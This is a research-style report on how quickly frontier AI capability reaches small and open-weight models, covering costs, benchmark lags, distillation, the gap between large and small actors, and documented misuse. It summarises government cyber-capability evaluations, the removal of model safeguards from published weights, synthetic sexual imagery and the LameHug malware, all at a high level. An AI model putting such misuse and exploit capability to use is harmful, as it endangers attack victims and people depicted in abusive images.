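Few organisations handle that many contracts, and hosted models keep getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark, multiplying its lowest available price per token by the number of tokens it used. They then tracked how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If a $5 model's price fell fivefold, the company with the rented GPU would need 2.7 million contracts to break even instead of 535,000.

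But prices fell much more slowly for weaker models. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the price of reaching a score in the highest group fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest group. A task that an 8B model can learn probably belongs nearer the bottom of this range. At 1.7-fold a year, a $1 price would fall to $0.59 in a year, and the break-even point would rise from 2.7 million contracts to about 4.5 million.

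Some of the savings also reach people who run their own models. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell about threefold a year, which they attributed to better methods. Their data end before the GPU price rises of 2026, which affect providers as well as people renting their own GPUs. They also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed level or risen, because people were using larger models that generated longer reasoning. A customer who always moves to the newest model may therefore never pay less.

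The objection is mostly right about price. The Toronto team had 8,567 reports from six years. If each report is 2,000 tokens, a hosted model priced at $5 per million tokens could process them all for about $86, much less than the cost of having experts label the training data. A hospital needs a reason other than the token price to fine-tune its own model for such a task.

### Control, privacy and permanence

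People who have a model's weights can fix its faults themselves. When volunteers reported problems with Sunflower, Sunbird's team wrote new training examples to correct them. Someone who finds the same fault in Gemini has to wait for Google, which may have little commercial reason to improve Gemini's Lugbara. Having the weights also lets people remove a model's safeguards.

They can also keep using the same model for as long as they like. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some older models became more expensive, usually because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them. A business that relied on such a model would have had to pay more or switch. A hospital with its own copy does not have to repeat its safety checks whenever a provider changes something, but it still needs to check the model from time to time because the records change. In Toronto, the length and vocabulary of the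 reports and the share that mentioned a fracture all differed between the training year and the test years.

Privacy is the strongest reason for hospitals to use small models, but it can mean accepting a weaker model. Xu and colleagues could not send records outside the hospital, and their server had only three old GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. They left out 70B models. Some of the smaller models used a 16-bit format that the GPUs could not handle, so the software had to expand those weights to 32 bits and move part of the model into ordinary memory.

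## How much frontier capability reaches small models, and how soon?

Small models that fit on one gaming graphics card have matched the test scores of the world's best models after about 6 to 12 months. The best open-weight models of any size take roughly three to six months to catch up on general tests, but most are far too large for a home computer. Test scores probably make small models look closer to the best than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests and small models know fewer facts.

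### Models that fit on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long the abilities of the best models, often called the frontier, take to reach hardware that a person might own. It first worked out the largest model that a top gaming card could hold. A model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter when its weights are stored at about 4 bits each. Intermediate results for 8,000 tokens of text take about 7 GB more, and the software needs another 2 GB. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the newer 32 GB RTX 5090.

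They then collected scores for the best small models and for the frontier. They fitted a straight line to each group's top scores by release date and took the average time between the two lines as the lag. The table shows the lag on each of their four measures, along with the highest scores in their data.

| Measure | Average lag | Best small model by August 2025 | Best model of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
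| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | 74% | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | 82% | 87% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | 53 | 69 |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 months | 1,382 | 1,461 |

The first three rows are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. LM Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like chess ratings. GPT-5's 79-point lead over the best small model means that voters should prefer GPT-5 about 61% of the time. Small models' ratings were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

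Bigger graphics cards account for some of the progress. If Epoch AI had kept the limit for the older card, the best small model's score on GPQA Diamond would have been 69% instead of 74%.

The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also small for reasoning models, some of which write 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length the intermediate results take about 16 GB, which by the same arithmetic leaves room on the newer card for only about 25 billion parameters. Several of the highest-scoring small models had 30 to 32 billion. Epoch AI notes that software can shrink the intermediate results, so those models could still fit, but running them at full strength on a home computer takes careful setup.

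### The lag depends on the test

DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, released in January 2025, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had reached four months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 74%, which GPT-4o had reached eight months earlier. The model was therefore four or eight months behind, depending on the benchmark.

The lag varies even more among other small models in Epoch AI's data. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates, gives the months between each model's release and that of the first frontier model in the data to score at least as high. Some older frontier models have no score on some tests, so a few of the true lags could be longer.

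| Small model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi 4, 15B (December 2024) | 3 | 7 | at least 18 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B (January 2025) | 4 | 8 | no rating |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 30B (July 2025 version) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tencent's Hunyuan 4B (August 2025) | 11 | 17 | no rating |

A single score is a poor measure of how far a small model lags behind the frontier overall. Phi 4 was three months behind on doctoral-level science questions, but visitors to LM Arena rated it below the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Gemma 3 was a year behind on the science questions, but its LM Arena rating nearly matched that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from five months earlier. Phi 4 may have been better at exams than at conversation, and Gemma 3 the reverse.

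The Hunyuan model had about 4 billion parameters and scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, compared with Claude's 77%. Its small size can't fully explain that gap, since an 8B model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also used some developer-reported scores when it had no independent ones, and these tend to be slightly higher.

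### Where did small models stand in 2026?

Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025, but its later data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which is 150 for GPT-5. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released on 25 February 2026, scores 144.9 in the May 2026 edition. Epoch AI lists it as a hosted version of a 35B model, a size within the limit for the newer gaming card.

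OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, ten months earlier. In a later edition of Epoch AI's index, which tracks the frontier since 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 at the end of March 2025, which would make the lag about 11 months. The best model of any size in late February 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, nearly 12 points above that level. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gap also corresponds to about ten months.

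All three calculations put the small model near the slow end of the earlier range. But they rest on one model, and the margin of error on its score, 141 to 151, would put the lag anywhere between about 3 and 14 months. The hosted version may also perform differently from downloaded and quantized weights. The update gives no sign that small models caught up with the frontier after August 2025, and it is too imprecise to show whether they fell further behind.

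### The best open models are much larger

Most published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones set no limit on model size. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. GPT-4 had been out for 14 months before DeepSeek-V2 matched it, while in mid-2024 the 405B version of Llama 3.1 was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

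Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compared the best open model on each day with earlier frontier models, and counted a frontier model as matched unless the frontier model was clearly better. When the open model had to score higher to count as a match, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro from November, so it was five months behind at release under the stricter rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

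Few people could run the models behind these figures at home. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At 4 bits, its weights take up about 377 GB. Holding them would require twelve 32 GB gaming cards, and processing text would require additional memory. A company or a well-funded laboratory can rent a machine of that size, and anyone can pay a hosting service to run the model. Claims that open models are four months behind usually refer to models of this kind.

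Even for GLM-5.2, the lag varies with the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it matched GPT-5.4, a model from 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis index. In the same comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, so matching an older model can still leave a large gap.

### Cyber attacks and long tasks

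Governments have looked most closely at cyber skills, since open models' lag behind the frontier gives defenders some time to prepare before a new ability becomes available to anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

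The shorter lag comes from tests on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for people with some technical background to suitable for security experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

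The longer lag comes from simulated attacks that a model must plan and carry out alone. The main one takes 32 steps through a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was only five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the simulated attack it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even at release.

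This fits the idea that open models fall further behind on long tasks, where one failed step can block all the later ones. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has far fewer simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

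Other tests of the Z.ai models broadly agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on a cyber version of its index. Epoch AI's tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure does not show that the gap widened again. Epoch AI also found open models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

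An open model that is only months behind the best closed models can still fail completely on the hardest problems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, another large open model, in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. That result may be out of date for open models in general. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, though a published fix makes an attack easier to develop.

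AISI published no results for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, and GLM-5.2 is nearly 20 times too large for one. Small models are probably more than four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, but these tests can't show how much more.

### The densing law

Another way to measure progress is to ask how quickly the model size needed for a given score falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's "capability density" as its effective size divided by its actual size. They estimated the effective size as follows:

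1. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a formula for how loss falls as size increases.
2. They fitted a second formula for how benchmark scores rise as loss falls.
3. For any other model, they took its benchmark scores and worked backwards to the size a reference model would need to match them.

If a 3B model scores as well as a 6B reference model would, its density is 2. Among open base models released from 2023 onwards, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that continued, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall about twelvefold in a year.

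Epoch AI's index allows a rough check of the densing law against data outside the original set. In July 2025 a 235B version of Qwen3 scored 145.8. Seven months later the 35B Qwen model scored 144.9, which is the same within the margin of error. The model was smaller by a factor of 6.7, compared with the 4.4 that the densing law predicts. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their active parameters fell by a similar factor, from 22 billion to 3 billion.

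The law also gives a rough idea of when a model small enough for a gaming card might match a large open model. Going from GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters to 40 billion would take a little over four halvings, or about 14 months, so around August 2027. This is only an extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues measured base models on a handful of public benchmarks, so tuning to those benchmarks could be mistaken for rising density. Some of the team worked for ModelBest, a company that develops small models.

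The densing law describes how much ability fits into a model of a given size, not how far small models lag behind the frontier. Small models can become several times denser in a year and still be as far behind the best models as before, because those models have improved too.

### Do small models copy skill or only style?

Alpaca's success in 2023 led many developers to fine-tune small models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaMA, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

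But on tests of factual questions, programming and academic knowledge, which have known answers, the imitation models did little or no better than the models they started from, unless the training data closely covered the task. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which impressed the raters, but few of its abilities. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding general training examples barely helped. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from improving their base models than from copying a better chatbot.

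Distilled reasoning models weakened this conclusion in 2025. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek's distilled version scores 62% and 74%. The 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond suggests that the distilled model learned to solve problems better, since confident phrasing doesn't help with multiple-choice questions. The training data probably made the difference. DeepSeek's examples showed the steps that led to an answer, while a typical ChatGPT reply in 2023 gave little more than the answer.

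The older finding still partly holds, because the student model matters as much as what it is taught. DeepSeek's 14B student, trained in the same way in January 2025, scored only 48% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later an 8B student reached 61%, but it had a newer teacher and a newer base model, Qwen3, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Tuning to the tests

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without making it more useful. Test questions may end up in the training data, or a team may keep adjusting its model until its score on a public test improves. Epoch AI warned in its gaming-card study that small open models are more likely than others to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the study's figures suggest.

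Private tests, whose questions the organisers keep secret, are harder to tune for. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from the team behind one such test, WeirdML, compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

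Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around R1's release and had grown since. The two sets of tests shared no benchmarks, so their agreement makes the general trend more believable.

Tuning is a likely reason for the difference, but not the only possible one. Test organisers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies' software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have helped closed models pass thresholds sooner. The team also had to reject thresholds where an important model was missing from the results. They left most of those decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 but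 overruled some.

The comparison covered open models of any size and did not look at small ones separately. If tuning hides a further four months of lag for small models too, the lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card becomes roughly 10 to 16. It could well be longer, given Epoch AI's warning about small models.

A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* had both Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27B version of Qwen3.6. He sometimes chose the small model because it handled dull work well and needed close supervision, which made him keep up with what the code was doing. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that some users care less about how far small models lag behind the frontier than about whether one is good enough for a particular job.

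### Facts take up space

Small models have gained much more in reasoning than in knowledge. Distillation added 15 points to Qwen2.5-32B's score on GPQA Diamond but only 4 on MMLU-Pro, which covers a broader range of subjects. The fine-tuned models for emergency departments and Ugandan languages were also weak in knowledge.

The likely reason is that a model can learn a method of reasoning once and apply it to many problems, while each unrelated fact takes up its own storage space. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, the same estimate as for LoRA adapters, an 8B model can hold at most about 2 GB of information, a 40B model 10 GB, and GLM-5.2 nearly 190 GB. Better training data can help a developer choose what to store in a smaller model, but it can't make everything fit.

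A small model can look facts up instead of storing them, but it still has to find the right passage and use it correctly, and looking facts up did little to improve the Nigerian pregnancy assistant. So models that run on a gaming card may match last year's frontier models in reasoning well before they match them in knowledge.

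## Does cheaper capability narrow the gap between large and small actors?

Cheaper training lets small actors do what only large ones could do before. But large actors can use the same improvements to build better models, so the gap doesn't necessarily narrow. Small actors gain more when someone publishes a trained model, because they don't have to pay to train it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

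This argument was first made about data, when Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would happen if AI systems could learn from less of it. They found that a company with little data could reach a given level of performance sooner (the "access effect"), but every company would also get more performance out of the data it already had (the "performance effect"). So they considered the obvious guess, that companies with a lot of data would face more competition, only partly right.

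Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same reasoning to computing power. Their model has two steps:

> performance = f_a( f_h( investment ) )

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations and depends on hardware prices. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a developer's methods get from each operation. Both functions improve over time. In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. This drop let people with $5 match the 2017 result, but it also let people with $1,000 aim for a better one.

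The basic version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and actors can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relaxed all three assumptions.

### An example with two companies

Suppose performance is the base-10 logarithm of efficiency times budget, so each extra point requires ten times the budget or ten times the efficiency. A large company spends $100 million to train a model, and a small one spends $1 million.

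| | Large company | Small company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (efficiency 1) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| After a tenfold gain in efficiency | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| After a second tenfold gain | 10 | 8 | 2 |

After two tenfold gains, the small company has reached the large one's starting point but is still two points behind. The gap stays constant because the logarithm gives both companies the same number of points for the same gain. Pilz and colleagues did not claim that real performance follows any particular curve.

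### How long does the small company wait?

The small company needs a 100-fold gain in efficiency to reach 8. The table shows how long that takes at different rates of progress. The last column also accounts for cheaper hardware, using Pilz and colleagues' figure that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, so the times in that column may be too short for now.

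| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years to a 100-fold gain | Years with cheaper hardware as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Researchers have published estimates across this whole range, partly because they measure different things.

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. The study covers only a model's original training, not fine-tuning or reasoning training.

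The newer, 6-fold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more computation required data on how much a model improves when its developer adds computation and changes nothing else. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's. The original LLaMA models implied a gain of 5-fold a year, Llama 2 4-fold and Llama 3.1 20-fold. Averaging across the families gave 6-fold, but the uncertainty ran from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

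The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an online analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it measures how fast the least training computation used to reach that score fell. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. In one example, a 30B Qwen3 model outscored the 72B version of Qwen2.5 after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training computation, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

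This method includes the gains from distillation and reasoning training, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out, but its estimates are fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that each trend line is based on only a few models, and that some lines give absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

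The two sides' overall estimates are closer than their headline numbers. The overall estimate in the 60-fold analysis is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold. The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of 10-fold and a range of 2- to 50-fold. At 10-fold, the small company would wait two years. Across the article's range, the wait would be between 14 months and more than six years.

The lowest figure, a 1.57-fold rise in efficiency a year, comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data contributed about three times as much of the gain as better methods. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, which would take one A100 about 19 hours at the speed Meta achieved with LLaMA-65B, and they left out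 machine-written training data and reasoning training. The result is a reasonable guide to what a hobbyist could gain from public recipes and web data alone, but it is probably too low for a company with $1 million.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year and argues that they measure different things. One of them, from Gundlach and colleagues in *The Price of Progress*, measures how fast models become cheaper to run, so it is weak evidence of how soon a small company could train one.

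The higher estimates are more relevant to a company trying to catch up, because it can learn from existing models. But this also exposes a weakness in the two-company example. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a follower much more than the leader. To the extent that progress comes from distillation, the gap should shrink.

### What changes when someone publishes the weights?

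If the large company publishes its model on the day it finishes training, the small company immediately has a model with a performance of 8 and still has its $1 million. The years in the table no longer apply, because the small company doesn't have to train anything.

Even if the leader keeps its model private, another developer can publish a similar one. A rival with $25 million needs only a fourfold gain in efficiency to match the large company's first model. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, that takes about nine months, compared with 2.6 years for the small company on its own. Once the rival publishes its weights, people with $1,000 can have the model too. The delay therefore depends on how far the best-funded publisher is behind the leader, and the small actor's own budget hardly matters. Measured lags are consistent with this, at roughly 3 to 6 months for the best open-weight models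 and 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card.

Pilz and colleagues also discuss hosted models, which give small actors access to capabilities they could never afford to train. The owner of a hosted model can still charge for use, watch for abuse and block customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all three. Theft, or a leak like LLaMA's, would have a similar effect.

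This shortcut depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. If they stopped, small actors who wanted better models would have to wait until training was cheap enough, or distil hosted models whose owners allowed it or failed to prevent it.

### When does a lead stop mattering?

A lead loses its value when a task has a performance ceiling. Suppose that nothing above 9 is useful in the two-company example. The large company reaches 9 after one tenfold gain and the small one after three, which takes just under four years at 6-fold a year. After that, the two are equal. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Finding mentions of fractures in radiology reports may be close to its ceiling too, since a fine-tuned 4B model did nearly as well as an unaltered 27B one.

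But a small difference in accuracy can still be valuable when both systems are close to perfect. Tucker and colleagues calculated that a system with 99% accuracy can do a task 99 times, on average, before its first mistake, while one with 99.9% accuracy can do it 999 times. If one mistake ruins a 32-step job, the first system finishes the job 72% of the time and the second 97%. A follower that looks only one percentage point behind on a benchmark may therefore be much less useful for long tasks.

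The large company may also earn more from the same performance. Tucker and colleagues point out that a 5% increase in use of a service is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. A company that leads early can also build its model into products that are hard to leave, and so keep its customers after it loses its technical lead.

### When does a small lead decide everything?

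In direct competition, a company's performance relative to its rivals can matter more than its absolute performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a firm that reacts slightly faster takes the profit and the second-fastest may get nothing. Lawyers arguing against each other and entertainment companies competing for the same audience are in a similar position. If both sides' models improve by the same amount, the weaker side can do things it couldn't do before but still loses.

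Thresholds can also favour the leader. Nobody will buy a self-driving car that is nearly safe enough, so the first company to make one that is safe enough has the market to itself until others catch up. An efficiency gain that takes only the leader past the threshold therefore makes the market more concentrated.

Many other uses don't depend on having the best model. A clinic that needs its letters translated gains from the access effect even if richer hospitals have better models. So does a criminal whose victims have no AI defences. Better models may also help defenders, so Tucker and colleagues expected the overall effect on misuse to vary by field.

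### Growing budgets and secret methods

The assumption of constant budgets is the easiest to reject. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training budgets. But the computation used to train the largest models has been growing at a similar rate, about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

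If the large company in the example quadruples its budget every year, it will be spending $1.6 billion after two years. To match the model the large company builds that year, the small company then needs a 1,600-fold gain, which at 6-fold a year takes 4.1 years instead of 2.6. Small actors still get better models every year, but they fall further behind.

Developers don't all have the same methods either. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrets to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. With efficiency improving 6-fold a year, the small company would wait about seven months longer if the large company's private methods made it three times as efficient. Secrecy did not last long for reasoning models, though. OpenAI kept its method for o1 private,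 but about two months later DeepSeek had a model that matched o1-preview on some mathematics tests, and two months after that it published the weights of its R1 model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raise a different problem: some methods help more when a developer uses more computation. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance both had to reach. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they estimated that all the improvements since 2012 had produced a 3,360-fold gain, compared with only about 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations. They concluded that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have.

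This objection is weaker than it looks, because one A100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about a minute. At $1.60 an hour for an older GPU, $1 million buys roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as GPT-3 took and well above the level at which the estimate was 3,360-fold. So the small company would have got most of the benefit. The largest models in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for real budgets extrapolate far beyond what was tested.

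### Know-how

Training a large model takes engineering experience as well as money and published methods. Pilz and colleagues note that splitting the work across thousands of GPUs without leaving many of them idle is a hard engineering problem. Training can also become unstable, as it did on one of Patel and Han's datasets even though they worked at a tiny scale with a recipe based on GPT-3. Even Meta used most of its GPU time for LLaMA on work other than the final runs, and a less experienced team might waste more.

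Published weights remove most of the know-how barrier, because people who download a model get the result of the expert work without repeating it. They still need some skill to fine-tune it, but much less than they would need to train a new model, as the one-week course project on emergent misalignment showed.

### Who can afford to run the model?

Even when a model's weights are free, users still have to pay for inference, and models increasingly depend on it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, but it made the models considerably more expensive to run. Similarly, the 30B Qwen3 model took a tenth as much computation to train as the older 72B model, but it cost more to use because it wrote far more tokens at a similar price per token.

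Spending more on running a model could bring the gap back. Suppose a large and a small company download the same model, and its performance on a problem rises by one point whenever they spend ten times as much on running it. If the large company can spend 100 times as much per problem as the small one, it is two points ahead again. In practice, extra spending often stops helping sooner than this. When the s1 team made its model reason for longer, the gains levelled off after the team had extended its reasoning about six times.

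A single task also often costs little. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Someone who can afford one exploit at that price may still be unable to afford checking every program a government uses. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that, in defence, a large company can run many more copies of a model than rivals with an equally good one. Running costs probably limit how much a small actor can do at once more than which tasks it can do, though there is little direct evidence on how often they stop small actors from using open models.

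## What harm have less-resourced actors done with small models, and what could they do?

The clearest harm so far comes from small, downloadable image models, which people have used to make sexual pictures of real people and of children. Few cases of harm from small language models have been documented, and the best-known involve two states and a university. A small group could easily afford the computing for a phishing or propaganda campaign, but the campaign wouldn't necessarily do more damage than one without AI. In the most serious demonstrations of cyberattacks, researchers used open models far too large to run on a home computer.

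### Marginal risk

Criminals wrote phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords, long before language models existed. They can also try to get a hosted chatbot to write one. So we shouldn't blame a published model for every fraud involving it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how far they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow.

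They proposed six steps for judging it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For a gang that writes phishing emails with an 8B model, the steps might go like this:

1. Specify the threat. The gang sends fake invoices to the staff of a mid-sized company.
2. Work out the risk without open models. The gang could write the emails itself, reuse old ones or try a hosted chatbot.
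3. Look at existing defences, such as spam filters and a rule that two people must approve large payments.
4. Find evidence of the added risk. A trial might show that the model's emails fool more people, or that the gang can send ten times as many for the same money.
5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. The two-person rule works about as well against a fluent email as against a clumsy one.
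6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the gang has the skill to run the model.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyber attacks and bioweapons. They found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They thought this partly explained why the debate was so bitter, because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions without saying so. Several members of the team worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Open models were also much weaker in early 2024, and the team expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

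The test can miss risk that builds up over a quick series of releases. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release has a low marginal risk, but the total increase after ten may be large. It therefore helps to compare a new model with what people could do some years ago, as well as with last month's models.

### Sexual images

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to several reports that Casper and colleagues cite. One of these reports is from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material.

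Image models caused this sort of harm well before ChatGPT. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It was a variant of pix2pix, an image model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original code repository closed. Extortionists have since used it to make fake pictures of people, which they threaten to release unless the victims pay.

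The marginal risk is high here. People could already make fakes with photo-editing software, but each picture took skill and time. A company that hosts an image model can refuse such requests and close the user's account, but nobody can do this when someone runs the model at home. Existing defences are also weaker against generated pictures, because websites find much of this material by comparing files with a database of known images, which doesn't include new ones.

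Making a sexual image of a child is already abuse, whereas a phishing email does harm only if someone falls for it. Casper and colleagues do not say how many victims there have been, and the number of DeepNude downloads doesn't measure how many people used it on someone's photograph.

### Malware and a military chatbot

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug in emails to government officials. The malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for collecting information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. It is unclear what, if anything, the attackers obtained.

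LameHug is a real attack that used a small open model, but the model's contribution was probably modest because a competent programmer could have written similar commands in advance. The attackers also relied on a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut off their access.

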